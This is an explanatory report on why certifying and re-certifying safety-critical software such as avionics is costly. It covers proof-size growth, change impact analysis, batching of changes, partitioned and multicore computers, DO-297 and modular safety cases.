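Feiler and colleagues considered two values for the rework share (30% and 50%) and two for the share of errors caught (33% and 66%). With the lower value of each, the saving falls to $717 million, or about 8%. *ROI Analysis of the System Architecture Virtual Integration Initiative* (Hansson, Helton and Feiler, 2010) describes its estimates as conservative, yet the 26.1% saving uses the higher value of both. The programme's members also paid for the SEI's work on it.

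The calculation still shows why integration could dominate the cost of a large system. In its table of removal costs, 62% of the rework cost arises at integration, mostly from errors in the requirements. This rework would cost more for a certified system than for an ordinary one, because correcting a requirement at that stage also means redoing the reviews, tests and trace data that depended on it. The problem persisted after the original study. The Software Engineering Institute's *You Can't Wait for ROI for Model-Based Engineering and Analysis* (2023) lists shortages of processor speed, memory or bandwidth, discovered only during integration and test, among the primary causes of delay in military systems.

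### Proofs that grow with the square

Mathematical proof provides better data on growth because researchers can count the lines in every finished proof. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) covers 15,018 lemmas, or intermediate results, with about 215,000 lines of proof. People wrote the proofs in Isabelle, a program that checks each step.

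They measured a statement's size by counting the distinct defined terms needed to write it, including all the terms inside those definitions. They measured the size of its proof by counting the lines in the proof and in every lemma from the same project that it relied on. For each project, they fitted a quadratic curve, in which proof size depends on the square of statement size. R² measures how well a curve fits, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

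| Project | Lemmas | R², raw size | R², idealised size |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, invariants | 2,790 | 0.845 | 0.937 |
| seL4, match between two specifications | 4,143 | 0.724 | 0.799 |
| seL4, access control | 724 | 0.735 | 0.889 |
| seL4, information flow | 1,665 | 0.154 | 0.730 |
| JinjaThreads, a Java-like language | 5,215 | 0.457 | 0.694 |
| A solver for logic problems | 481 | 0.798 | 0.802 |

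The raw measure failed for information flow, where the fitted curve bends slightly downwards. Many of those statements mentioned large definitions that their proofs never used. The idealised measure leaves out unused definitions and fits better in every project. On its curve for the seL4 invariants, a statement of size 400 needs about 5,300 lines of proof, and one of size 800 needs about 24,300.

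Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, informally explains why proof length grows quadratically. Proving n properties across k lines of code takes something like n × k lines of proof, and larger systems tend to have more of both. In a microkernel, each feature can disturb data that other features use, so engineers must check every invariant against every feature. An earlier study by the same group found that effort grows in proportion to proof length, which suggests that effort also grows quadratically.

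If that held for a kernel with a specification twice the size of seL4's, the proof would take 44 person-years instead of 11. Development, at COCOMO's average exponent of 1.15, would rise only from 2.2 person-years to about 4.9. The ratio of proof to development would go from five to nine, so the cost of proof may grow faster than the cost of development as systems get larger.

That calculation extrapolates far from the finding. Four of the six projects concern the same kernel, and all of them used the same proof assistant. The 15,018 points are not independent, because each lemma's size includes the lemmas it depends on. The idealised measure can't be used for forecasting because it requires a finished proof. A manager couldn't use another project's curve either, because the coefficient on the squared term varies almost 700-fold between projects. Matichuk notes that no general rule is possible,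 since Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state but went unproved for more than 350 years. The results describe proofs that people wrote by hand, and the cost could grow differently when software writes them. DO-178C doesn't require such proofs at any level, so most applicants never face this cost.

### Size, coupling and criticality

The costs attributed to size may actually come from coupling (how much the parts depend on one another) and criticality (how much harm a failure would do). Large systems often have more of both. If so, a large system with well-separated parts could cost less to certify than a small, tightly coupled one.

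The proof data give this objection some support. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) compares several verified systems and argues that specification size matters more than code size. CertiKOS, an operating system kernel, has about three-quarters as much code as seL4 and a little over half as much proof. But specification size doesn't fully explain the amount of proof either. CertiKOS has a slightly shorter specification than SeKVM, another manually verified system, but about four times as much proof.

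The post also calculates that if the cost of proof grows with the square of the specification's size, dividing a system into k equal and independent modules reduces the total to 1/k, because each of the k modules costs 1/k² as much as the whole. Ten such modules would cost the same to verify as a single undivided system about a third of their combined size. In practice the saving is smaller, since the modules' specifications add up to more than the original and somebody has to prove that the modules work together. Some systems are hard to divide at all. In seL4, according to the post, "almost everything is connected to everything else", and much of the effort went into proving properties of the whole kernel.

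Criticality works in a similar way. Under DO-178C, a large program at Level D has far fewer objectives to meet than a small one at Level A. If engineers can show that the large program cannot disturb the small one, each can keep its own level. Otherwise the large program may also need Level A evidence, which is very expensive to produce for a program of its size.

Size still matters on this view, because it makes a poor architecture more expensive. *The ROI of systems engineering*, an analysis of the 161 COCOMO II projects, puts the cost difference between minimal and very thorough work on architecture and risks at 18% for small projects and 92% for very large ones. These percentages come from COCOMO's architecture rating at 10,000 and 10 million lines, so they restate the model rather than test it. In one example from the paper, a system's designers assumed that almost all messages would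 be short, and most of the project's rework came from a requirement to handle messages of over a million characters.

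## Why a small change can cost as much as the first approval

After a system is certified, engineers continue to correct faults, replace discontinued parts and add functions that customers want. Most of these changes are small, but the cost of re-certification often depends on the size of the whole system. The cause is the same coupling that makes large systems expensive to certify initially. Before reusing old evidence, engineers have to show which parts a change can affect.

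### One changed function, step by step

The thrust reverser logic from the coverage example checks the pilot's command and the weight on the wheels. Suppose a wheel sensor occasionally gives a false signal for a few hundredths of a second, and the manufacturer wants the software to ignore any signal shorter than a fifth of a second. The change might take five lines of code.

The work starts with a change request, which records the fault and the versions of the software that contain it. Engineers then carry out a change impact analysis to work out which requirements, code, tests and safety claims the change affects. IEC 61508 requires this analysis for changes that affect earlier work. The analysis must identify the affected modules and the earlier safety activities the team has to repeat. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara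 and Wnuk, 2016) describes a maker of industrial control systems where developers answer a dozen questions before they commit a change, including which documents need editing and which tests must be rerun.

For airborne software, a 2003 FAA order listed ten analyses to perform where they apply. One traces the change through requirements, design, code and tests. Others cover the remaining memory and processor time, the flow of data and control between components, the compiler and other tools, and any partitions. For the reversers, data flow matters most because the same wheel signals may also control the spoilers, panels that rise from the wings after touchdown to press the wheels onto the runway. Filtering the signal where it enters the computer would delay the spoilers too, but filtering it inside the reverser routine would not.

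Engineers then rewrite the requirement, the design and the code, with independent checks at the higher assurance levels. The filter adds a decision to the program, so it needs its own coverage tests. The team also reruns old tests to see whether the change has broken anything else, which is called regression testing. Depending on the change, regression testing can range from tests of a single module to test flights.

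The safety argument needs revision as well. The filter makes the reversers less likely to open in flight, but after a real landing they now open a fifth of a second later, and someone has to check whether the stopping distances were calculated without that delay. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (Steghöfer, Knauss and colleagues, 2019) reports on a focus group with two practitioners from car makers and one from a medical device company. It describes the established practice as producing safety arguments in one push near the end of development, or even just before an audit. A team that works this way may have to reconstruct much of its reasoning before it can amend the argument.

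Finally, the applicant resubmits, with a summary of the impact analysis and an index of the new, modified and reused documents.

### When nobody can bound the effect

Even so, an applicant does not have to start again. Under the FAA's 2003 order, parts of a program could keep their approval if analysis of control flow, data flow, memory and timing showed that the change did not affect them. For older software moving to DO-178B, the order also required less work on components that the change affected but did not alter. The applicant had to retest these components' requirements and interfaces, but might not have to measure test coverage of their internal code.

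It is hard to show that a change leaves the rest of the program unaffected. Adding five lines of code can shift other routines to new memory addresses when the compiler rebuilds the program, and can change when those routines run. If the routines share memory without protection, a fault in the new code can corrupt unrelated data. Engineers who can't rule out these effects have to rerun every test. If they also can't tell which documents relied on the old behaviour, they have to review every document.

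A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let C be the cost of the original evidence, a the share of it that engineers must redo, and M the cost of analysing and making the change. Then

re-certification cost = M + a × C.

Suppose the first approval costs $10 million and each change has a fixed cost of $0.3 million. A change that disturbs 2% of the evidence costs $0.5 million, which is 2% of the first approval plus the fixed cost. If nobody can show that any of the evidence still holds, all of it must be redone, and the same change costs $10.3 million, more than the first approval.

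Age can make a small change expensive, as coupling can. Current FAA guidance lets an applicant modify old software under the edition of DO-178 used for its original approval, but only if the applicant has maintained the plans, processes and tools and can still use them. Otherwise the applicant has to bring all its processes up to DO-178C. A new use can be expensive even if the code doesn't change. Software approved at Level 2 of DO-178A, an edition from the 1980s, is acceptable today for Levels B, C and D, but an applicant who wants to use it at Level A has to upgrade the whole development baseline.

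### Minor and major changes

Aviation regulators classify changes as minor or major. In the United States the rule is 14 CFR 21.93, and the FAA (2009) explains in a draft circular that the class determines the approval route and how early and closely the agency gets involved. The European rule, reproduced in EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on characteristics such as mass, structural strength and reliability.

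That definition suits a bracket better than a program, so regulators have added guidance for software. The FAA's 2003 order gave examples of changes that might be minor:

- adjusting a gain (a multiplier in a control calculation) within a band that the original tests covered
- reformatting maintenance information
- adding an output interface
- choosing among settings that the applicant had already verified.

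The order based the decision on whether a change could harm safety, and ruled out counting lines of code. Its warning signs included having less than 5% of memory or 10% of processor time in reserve, or having to redo more than half of the coverage analysis.

For a minor change, the applicant still had to do the analysis and testing, but could proceed without further oversight once the FAA had agreed that the change was minor. For a major change, the FAA or its designated engineer reviewed the plan beforehand and the documented results afterwards. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) replaced the order and dropped these chapters, partly because newer guidance covered the same topics. The FAA still expects an impact analysis, but now refers applicants to DO-178C for what it should contain.

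British guidance is stricter. According to the UK CAA's *Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 Examples of Major Changes per discipline*, a change to executable code at Level A or B is major if a failure could have at least a major effect, unless the change only varies a parameter within set bounds. The reverser filter would therefore count as major even if engineers could prove that it affected nothing else. The UK CAA's *GM 21.A.91 Classification of changes to a type certificate (TC)* also counts as major any change that an airworthiness directive makes mandatory. Authorities issue these directives to correct unsafe conditions, so repairs to known dangers get the closer review. This is reasonable because a hurried repair can introduce a new fault. However, the old fault stays in service during the review.

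Whether a change is classed as major or minor mainly determines how much of the work the regulator does. A minor change may need thousands of new tests if many parts of the program depend on each other, while a major change with well-understood effects may need few.

### Two cost curves

The best-known claim about re-certification costs comes from *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, which Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues wrote for the Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of BAE Systems and four other aerospace companies. They report that for all but the most trivial changes, the cost of re-certification depends on the size and complexity of the system, and that for many changes it approaches or exceeds the cost of the initial certification.

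They compare two curves of cost against the size of a change. One shows current practice, and the other shows the future they want, in which cost rises with the size and complexity of the change itself. Their claim suggests that a in the formula above is close to 1 for many changes today, and they want it to be smaller for smaller changes.

The curves are sketches without numbers, and the claim comes from analysis inside the member companies. Those companies knew their own costs, which outsiders rarely see, but the British Ministry of Defence was also funding them to develop modular certification as the remedy. Their experience was with military avionics and may not apply to railway signals or infusion pumps. The formula makes the claim plausible, since a team that has to repeat everything will spend more than it did the first time unless it has learned to work faster. It remains unclear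 how often teams have to repeat everything. Fenn and colleagues themselves presented the expected saving as an assertion, because their process for incremental certification was still immature at the time.

### How engineers trace the effects

Practitioners try to limit how much work they repeat by analysing how a change affects the existing safety evidence. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 97 people in 28 countries about this analysis. Aerospace was the most common field. Of the 84 who answered questions about when they did the analysis, 43% had done it for the re-certification of a modified system in most or all of their projects, and 24% had never done it for that purpose.

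Most of the tracing was manual. For 11 of the 14 types of evidence in the survey, the most common answer was "fully manual", which means reading documents and asking colleagues. Respondents named insufficient tool support as their most frequent difficulty. Better tools may not be enough, though. *Survey on Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis in Practice*, a longer account of the same survey by de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, found that neither experience nor automation seemed to help people much in avoiding the difficulties.

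Changes affected the results of manual checks, such as reviews and inspections, more often than any other evidence. These results are expensive to replace because people have to produce them again. Safety cases changed less often than de la Vara and colleagues expected. About 29% of respondents had seen changes affect a safety case in few projects or none. Teams may have written their safety cases after most changes were over, or the changes may not have mattered to the safety argument. A more worrying explanation is that teams changed the evidence but left the argument as it was.

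The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and personal contacts, so the sample may not represent the industry. The survey also measured how often things happened but not what they cost.

Borg and colleagues interviewed 14 people in Sweden and India who worked on a SIL 2-certified control system with over a million lines of code. Developers did about one impact analysis a week, at one to two hours each, or 50 to 100 hours a year. One senior engineer estimated that the analysis took a tenth of the time needed to resolve a normal issue, or about four hours in a working week.

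The estimates behind these averages varied widely. One interviewee put the average analysis at five minutes, while three put it at one to two days. This is partly because people could not separate the analysis from the work of understanding the fault, which they would have done anyway. One developer thought the exploratory work would take almost as long without the formal analysis.

If a tenth is about right, the analysis is a small part of the cost of a change. The bigger risk is that a poor analysis leads the team to repeat too much work or miss something dangerous. The interviewees struggled with requirements, documents and tests, and especially with finding tests that a change affects only indirectly. They did not describe tracing effects through source code as a major challenge. One said of the answers he gave on the form, "I cannot evaluate it. I am the judge." A developer with those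 doubts and a certificate at stake has good reason to rerun more tests than necessary.

### Why firms save changes up

If each approval costs about the same however many changes it covers, a firm can save money by submitting several changes together. Fenn and colleagues expect their method to reduce the need for this batching. The control system company grouped its impact analyses in a similar way. During early development it combined new work into large items and wrote one comprehensive analysis for each. It analysed individual changes only after the code was complete.

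A simple model shows how long a firm should wait. Suppose each approval has a fixed cost F, λ changes arrive evenly through each year, and each change costs d for every year it waits, in lost sales or in faults left uncorrected. If the firm seeks approval every T years, it spends F/T a year on approvals. A change waits T/2 years on average, so waiting costs λdT/2 a year. The total is

F/T + λdT/2.

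A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2F/λd).

The table applies this to ten changes a year, each costing $0.2 million per year of waiting. The figures are invented for illustration.

| | Approval costs $4 million | Approval costs $0.25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval | 2 years | 6 months |
| Changes in each batch | 20 | 5 |
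| Average wait | 1 year | 3 months |
| Approvals, per year | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Waiting, per year | $2 million | $0.5 million |

Because of the square root, making approval 16 times cheaper cuts the interval between submissions only to a quarter. A cost that rises with each change, such as testing that change alone, does not affect the interval, because the firm pays the same amount whether it submits changes separately or together. Only the fixed cost of a submission gives the firm a reason to batch changes. If re-certification cost were proportional to the size of the change, as the working group wants, firms could submit each change as soon as it was ready.

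The model leaves out differences in urgency between changes. A firm should seek separate approval for a repair when waiting for the next batch would cost more than F. If F is $4 million and the next batch is a year away, only a repair whose delay would cost more than $4 million qualifies. Passengers or patients may bear some of the losses from waiting, and in that case the firm will wait longer than society would want.

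Batching can also raise the cost of each approval. Batched changes can interact with one another as well as with the old code, which makes their combined effect harder to bound. A team that seeks approval every two years has to keep its old tools working and its experts available between approvals.

### What certification has held up

Sommerville and colleagues feared that certification would curtail deployment. De la Vara, Nair and colleagues, in *Towards a Model-Based Evolutionary Chain of Evidence for Compliance with Safety Standards*, suggest that it already does. They write that firms usually avoid modifying a system once it is certified, and that the cost of managing changed evidence can lead them to abandon certification. They also report a survey with 85 responses about certification. Effort, cost, complexity and paperwork made up about 61% of the discouraging factors, and trouble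 managing changes in products and standards made up another 21%. These responses are weaker evidence of curtailed deployment than a list of cancelled products would be, and some of those products might have been unsafe.

Delaying a security patch for avionics could cause harm, because attackers can exploit a known weakness until the patch is installed. A patch normally alters executable code, so under the British guidance it would usually be a major change at Levels A and B. The AIA (2022), a trade association of American aerospace manufacturers, also found that the guidance on impact analysis in DO-326A, the aviation security standard, does not fit the established process for software. An applicant may therefore have to analyse the same patch in two different ways. These are reasons to expect delay, but they do not establish how long patches are delayed, or how much of the delay comes from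 certification rather than from writing the patch and getting airlines to install it.

Safety equipment for light aircraft provides better support for the claim. An angle-of-attack indicator warns a pilot that the wing is close to stalling. For years, owners of amateur-built aircraft, which need no type certificate, could fit inexpensive indicators, while owners of factory-built aircraft had to find an approved model. In February 2014 the FAA simplified the approval, letting manufacturers certify by letter that their indicators met an industry standard. A broader reform of the rules for small aeroplanes took effect in 2017. The devices were already flying on other aircraft, so unfinished development cannot explain why certified aircraft lacked them. Price and a small market may explain part of it. The obstacle was also the cost of a first approval for each installation, so this case supports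 the general claim about certification more than the specific one about re-certifying changed software.

In July 2023 the US Department of Defense stopped accepting new F-35 fighters fitted with an upgraded set of computers. It resumed a year later with interim software suitable for training but not for combat. The delay is a poor example of certification holding up software, because the hardware had arrived late and the software was unstable in testing, and a cheaper approval process would not have made the software ready any sooner.

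## Partitioned computers and approval in stages

The cost of a change depends on how much existing evidence it invalidates, so engineers can lower it by designing computers in which most changes invalidate little. Older aircraft do this with hardware. Each function has its own box and processor, and a fault in the maintenance recorder can't corrupt the autopilot's memory because the two share none. This arrangement, called a federated architecture, is heavy and wastes computing power. In integrated modular avionics (IMA), several functions share one computer, which must keep them separate as the boxes did.

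EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) requires robust partitioning to isolate functions as well as separate boxes would, even when hardware fails or a program contains design errors. Sharing also creates new dangers, because one fault in the computer can disable several functions at once, and identical computers can all fail from the same design error.

### A schedule with three partitions

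ARINC 653 is an aviation industry specification for the interface between an operating system and the applications it runs. Each application runs in a partition, which has a fixed region of memory and fixed slots of processor time. The processor's hardware blocks access to memory outside that region. A timer ends each slot whether or not the application has finished. Partitions exchange data only through channels that the integrator, the company assembling the system, has defined beforehand.

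Suppose the thrust reverser logic from the earlier example shares a single-core processor with a flight management program and a maintenance recorder. The schedule repeats every 40 milliseconds. The figures are invented.

| Time slot (ms) | Partition | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | Thrust reversers | A |
| 8–18 | Flight management | C |
| 18–20 | Spare | |
| 20–28 | Thrust reversers | A |
| 28–36 | Maintenance recorder | D |
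| 36–40 | Spare | |

The reverser logic needs at most 6.5 ms of each 8 ms slot. Adding the filter for false wheel signals raises that to 6.7 ms, which still fits. The team has to redo the reverser application's requirements, reviews, tests, coverage and timing analysis, and check again that it works on the shared computer. Someone also has to recheck the stopping distances, because the filter's delay affects the aircraft however well the partitions work. The evidence for the operating system remains valid, as does the evidence for the other two applications if they don't rely on data that the filter alters.

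A change in timing can spread further. Suppose a new version of the flight management program needs 13 ms instead of 10. The integrator could give it the spare time from 18 to 20 ms and another millisecond at 36 ms, leaving every other slot where it was. It would be simpler to delay everything after the program by a millisecond, but the reverser logic would then start at 0 and 21 ms, at alternating intervals of 21 and 19 ms instead of a steady 20, and its engineers would have to show that this was harmless. Both fixes alter the schedule table. EASA gives such a table the same level as the software that uses it, which here is the operating system. The operating system must meet Level A because it protects a Level A application, so a change to a Level C program requires some Level A work.

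Partitions also limit how much work must be repeated when engineers can't bound a change's effects. Suppose the original evidence cost $10 million, of which $4 million was for the computer and operating system, $3 million for the reversers, $2 million for flight management and $1 million for the recorder. If the team couldn't bound the filter's effects, it would repeat only the $3 million of work on the reversers, plus the integration checks, instead of the full $10 million. Partitions don't limit the repeated work this way when the operating system changes, because every application depends on it.

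Krodel and Romanski (2008), in *Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration and Component Integration Considerations*, a research report for the FAA, agree that tests of one application may not need repeating when others are added. For this, the partitioning must be robust and the application's settings must be identical to those in the original tests. The integrator still has to check traffic on shared data buses and the use of interrupts, which can change when an application is added.

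### The six tasks of DO-297

DO-297, which RTCA published in 2005, divides the approval of such a system into tasks. Much of the process relies on each module's usage domain, a complete list of the conditions under which the module's evidence holds, such as permitted settings and rules for users. A module can be hardware, software or both.

| Task | What the applicant submits | What carries forward |
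|---|---|---|
| 1. Module | Plan, requirements, configuration index, test evidence and usage domain | Acceptance of the module for any application that stays within its usage domain |
| 2. Application | The application's evidence, its needs for memory and time, and proof that it respects the usage domain | Acceptance of the application when others join it |
| 3. Integrated system | System certification plan, and evidence that all the applications work together with the chosen settings | Credit towards the current aircraft |
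| 4. Aircraft | Evidence from installation, including ground and flight tests | Approval of this installation only |
| 5. Change | Impact analysis, new evidence for affected parts and updated records | Acceptance of the unaffected parts |
| 6. Reuse | The earlier acceptance data, and evidence that the new use fits its limits | Credit for the module or application without a fresh review of its data |

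The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval* (2013) follows this order. The agency accepts an application only after the modules it depends on, and a system only after its applications. An applicant can request an acceptance letter for a module or application, and a later project can then reuse that part without a new review of the original data. The FAA issues no such letters for Tasks 3 and 4, so a new aircraft needs its own integration evidence even if every module and application in its computer has already been accepted.

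Any revision to a component invalidates its letter, although the supplier can apply for a new one through the process for changes. Reusing the software also requires the same target hardware, and a processor from the same family doesn't automatically count as the same hardware. The FAA expects that the hardware will often have changed by the time someone wants to reuse the software, because parts go out of production quickly. On different hardware, the applicant has to show compliance with all the DO-178B and DO-297 objectives.

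EASA doesn't use acceptance letters, because it certifies aircraft, changes to aircraft, and equipment that meets a published technical standard. A manufacturer can get formal credit only through an equipment authorisation. One kind covers the shared computer and Task 1. Another covers applications installed on such a computer, and its "open" class lets a supplier add an application later while keeping credit for the computer and unaffected applications. Without an authorisation, an applicant can still reuse old evidence, but must take full responsibility for it and agree with EASA on how much to repeat. An undated FAA draft, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, would replace the 2013 circular with guidance close to EASA's, using equipment authorisations instead of letters for incremental certification.

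### Reusable software components

The FAA had already tried acceptance letters for software alone. Its *Reusable Software Components* (2004) covers components such as operating systems and software libraries, which a supplier may sell to many avionics makers. For each DO-178B objective, the supplier states whether it seeks full, partial or no credit, what it assumes about the user's system, and what work remains for the user. The first acceptance must be part of a real certification project. Once that project succeeds, the FAA writes a letter, and later users can rely on the letter if the component is unchanged and they stay within its limits.

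The supplier can't know what else will run on the computer, so the next user typically still has to analyse timing and memory, trace how data and control pass between the component and other software, and test the software on the actual hardware. The user must also check the supplier's assumptions. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) gives the example of a graphics library that draws the horizon on a pilot's display. If its developer assumed that the aircraft would never bank beyond 90 degrees, the library's tests are little evidence that it will work correctly in an aircraft that does.

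The same article provides one of the few estimates of how much effort reuse takes. Nick Bloom, an engineering manager at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, said that getting reused software approved through a different FAA office could take more than half the effort of the first certification. Much of that effort went into educating the new office and answering its questions. A letter that every office accepts could remove some of this work, but Bloom's figure doesn't measure the saving because he gave it before the scheme had a track record.

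Other manufacturers doubted that they would save anything. BAE Systems examined the scheme for the flight controls of the S-92 helicopter and found that adapting its components would cost more than the traditional approach. Its director of software engineering said that he would be more interested if he had four or five very similar applications. A simple calculation with invented percentages gives a similar number. If preparing for reuse adds 60% to the cost of the first approval, and each later approval then costs 35% of the original instead of 50%, the extra spending pays for itself at the fourth reuse. The first applicant also has less incentive to prepare for reuse because it bears the extra cost, while some of the benefit may go to its competitors.

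Operating systems are the best candidates because many products can use them and their evidence is expensive to produce. A vice president of LynuxWorks, an operating system supplier, estimated that one person could complete about 20 lines a day at Level A. At that rate, a kernel of 100,000 to 200,000 lines would take 5,000 to 10,000 working days, or roughly 23 to 45 person-years. LynuxWorks later obtained a letter for its LynxOS-178 system. The FAA still lists the circular as active.

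### The railway's three safety cases

European railways have long divided safety evidence by how widely it can be reused. Under the signalling standard EN 50129, a generic product safety case covers equipment such as a signalling computer, wherever a railway installs it. A generic application safety case covers a class of use, such as that computer running one country's signalling rules. A specific application safety case covers one installation, such as a particular station with its own track layout and wiring.

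Each safety case sets conditions for the next. For example, the product's supplier might require a certain maintenance interval, and the team at the station has to show that it keeps to that interval. If the railway adds a siding, the team revises only the specific case, as long as the new layout stays within the conditions of the other two. But if the product has a fault, every station that uses it may need a review.

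The generic application case has no close equivalent among the FAA's letters, which cover only modules and applications. It lets a railway reuse an argument about how the parts work together, as well as evidence about each part. This suits signalling because hundreds of stations may follow the same rules, while two aircraft types may combine the same parts differently. Modular safety cases deal with how engineers argue safely across these boundaries.

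### Fast updates on the Gripen E

Saab separates the flight-critical software of its Gripen E fighter from the tactical software, which handles systems such as sensors and weapons, so it can update tactical functions without recertifying the flight controls. Janes reports that the company wants to turn some software around in days and weeks instead of months and years.

In 2025 Saab used the Gripen E to test Centaur, an artificial intelligence agent for air combat made by the defence company Helsing. Helsing trained it in simulated fights by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. According to Helsing (2025), Centaur was given control of the aircraft over the Baltic Sea, manoeuvred it and told the pilot when to fire at a distant opponent. Saab's release, *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), reports three flights, beginning on 28 May. Shephard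 Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) instead reports that the first two took place in a simulator and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands in the third.

Saab's test pilot Marcus Wandt said in Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* that the work took less than half a year, from defining the scenario to the test flight. This shows how quickly Saab could integrate and fly new software, but it is weak evidence of how quickly Saab could certify it, because permission to test an agent with a pilot aboard requires much less evidence than approval for routine service. The companies announced test flights but no certificate for Centaur, and Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* calls the project a proof of concept with no announced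 date for operational use.

Separation also can't make Centaur's decisions safe. It can stop Centaur from corrupting the flight control software, but a command for a dangerous manoeuvre would still be properly formed and arrive through a permitted channel. Either the flight-critical software has to reject such commands, or the pilot has to intervene in time.

### Certifying less than a partition

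In *Reducing Certification Granularity to Increase Adaptability of Avionics Software* (2017), Rayrole, Faura and Gatti of Thales Avionics propose a way to change a few lines inside an application without recertifying the rest, an idea they first presented in 2013. Putting the changeable lines in their own partition would also isolate them, but they consider that too cumbersome for small pieces of code.

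In their scheme, the application's supplier leaves a gap for a customer to fill with a short program. The customer writes it in a restricted language, which could forbid pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) and require a limit on every loop. A compiler translates the program into simple instructions and calculates its longest possible running time from a table of how long each instruction takes. At start-up, an interpreter called the container checks that the program fits the memory and time available. The container then runs the program on request and lets it change only its own variables and those the application shares with it.

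Their example is an application that switches off some of an aircraft's computers when part of the power supply fails. The customer's program decides which ones. In flight, it selects every computer with a criticality rating below 5. If the customer typed 8 by mistake, the program would use the same memory and fit the same time limit, so the container would run it, and the application could shut down computers that the aircraft needed. Someone still has to certify the customer's program, and the supplier has to show that the application can cope with whatever the program returns.

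The compiler and container must also meet at least the assurance level of the computer they run on, so the scheme pays off only if customers make many small changes. Rayrole and colleagues report no trial on a real aircraft and no measured saving.

### When partitions slow each other down

The container's time limits are valid only if each instruction's worst-case time is known, and ARINC 653 schedules similarly depend on the worst-case times of whole applications. Multicore processors make these times much harder to establish. On a single core, only one partition runs at a time. The previous partition may have filled the cache, a small fast memory, with other data, but engineers can allow for this by assuming that the cache holds nothing useful at the start of each slot. On a multicore processor, partitions on different cores run at the same time and compete for shared caches, buses and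 main memory.

Suppose the integrator moves the maintenance recorder to a second core, where it runs at the same time as the reverser logic. The reverser logic reads main memory 20,000 times in each slot. Each read takes 50 nanoseconds when the other core is quiet, or 1 ms in total. If the recorder is also using memory heavily and each read takes 150 nanoseconds, the total rises to 3 ms. The reverser logic then needs 8.5 ms instead of 6.5, and the timer cuts it off at 8. Memory protection doesn't prevent this, because the recorder never accesses the reverser logic's memory. A new version of the recorder, a Level D program, can therefore invalidate the timing evidence for the reverser logic, a Level A program that nobody changed.

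Engineers can switch off all cores but one, which removes the competition between cores but also most of the benefit of having several. They can also reserve part of the cache for each core, limit how often a core may use memory, or keep the other cores idle while a critical partition runs. They can measure the remaining interference by running programs designed to cause as much of it as possible. All of this is difficult when the chip's maker keeps details of its internal connections secret.

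EASA published guidance on multicore processors, AMC 20-193, in 2022, and the FAA followed with AC 20-193 in 2024. Both developed from a 2016 position paper by an international group of certification authorities. The applicant has to identify how software on one core could interfere with software on another, prevent or limit that interference, and verify the result. An applicant who demonstrates robust partitioning of both time and resources may test applications and determine their worst-case execution times separately. Otherwise, any software still exposed to interference has to be tested with all the software running together in its final configuration. A change to one application can then mean repeating timing tests for the others, which partitioning was supposed to make unnecessary.

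Regulators have approved some multicore flight computers, so the guidance is workable, but each approval depends on a particular chip, its settings and the software running on it. Suppliers are still building tools to make such approvals routine. Military Embedded Systems' *Integrated DO-178C multicore certification solution will debut from Rapita, Wind River* reports a joint product from a testing company and an operating system supplier. The two companies call it the industry's first fully integrated product for guiding projects through multicore certification. This is a sales claim, and a buyer would still have to produce interference evidence for its own system.

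## Modular safety cases joined by contracts

Partitions can stop one program from disturbing another, but engineers still have to work out which parts of the safety argument a change has undermined. If the argument is one long document, they have to search all of it. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat's *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases* cites a preliminary safety case for airport surface surveillance that ran to about 200 pages. A modular safety case narrows the search by dividing the argument to match the structure of the system.

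### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. In GSN, a goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Notes of context state the conditions under which a claim applies. A GSN argument is a diagram of linked boxes, but a small one also works as a list. This one is invented and uses the thrust reverser program from earlier sections:

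- Goal 1: The software never opens the thrust reversers in flight. (Context: this aircraft type, in airline service.)
  - Strategy: Argue over each way in which the software could open them.
    - Goal 2: The reverser program opens them only if the pilot has commanded it and a wheel signal is on. (Solution: test results and coverage records.)
    - Goal 3: A wheel signal is on only when the wheels carry weight. (No support yet.)
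    - Goal 4: No other program can alter the reverser program's data or commands. (Support: the argument for the shared computer.)

Goal 3 is false as it stands, because the wheel sensors occasionally give brief false signals. With the filter from the earlier example, the engineers need only the weaker claim that no false signal lasts a fifth of a second. They also have to revise Goal 2 and rerun its tests. The diagram helps them find these claims, but as Jaradat and colleagues point out, it takes expert judgement to decide whether a claim still holds.

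A different argument, perhaps written by another company, supports Goal 4. Modular GSN adds symbols for links between arguments, including the "away goal", which refers to a claim in another module.

### Drawing boundaries around likely changes

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, which drew the two cost curves for re-certification, developed a method for building modular safety cases. Its engineers start by listing the changes they expect over the system's life. In the group's trial, these included new requirements from the Ministry of Defence, aircrew and regulators, replacements for obsolete hardware, and fixes for faults not yet found. There are far too many possible combinations of changes to analyse, so the engineers keep a short list, chosen by factors such as likelihood, size and relevance to safety.

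They then draw the module boundaries so that each likely change affects as few modules as possible. If airlines are likely to want a different filter time, for instance, the filter and the reverser logic belong in the same module. But different expected changes may favour different boundaries, and the best division of the argument may not suit the software. Fenn and colleagues report that many of the trial's scenarios required trade-offs like these.

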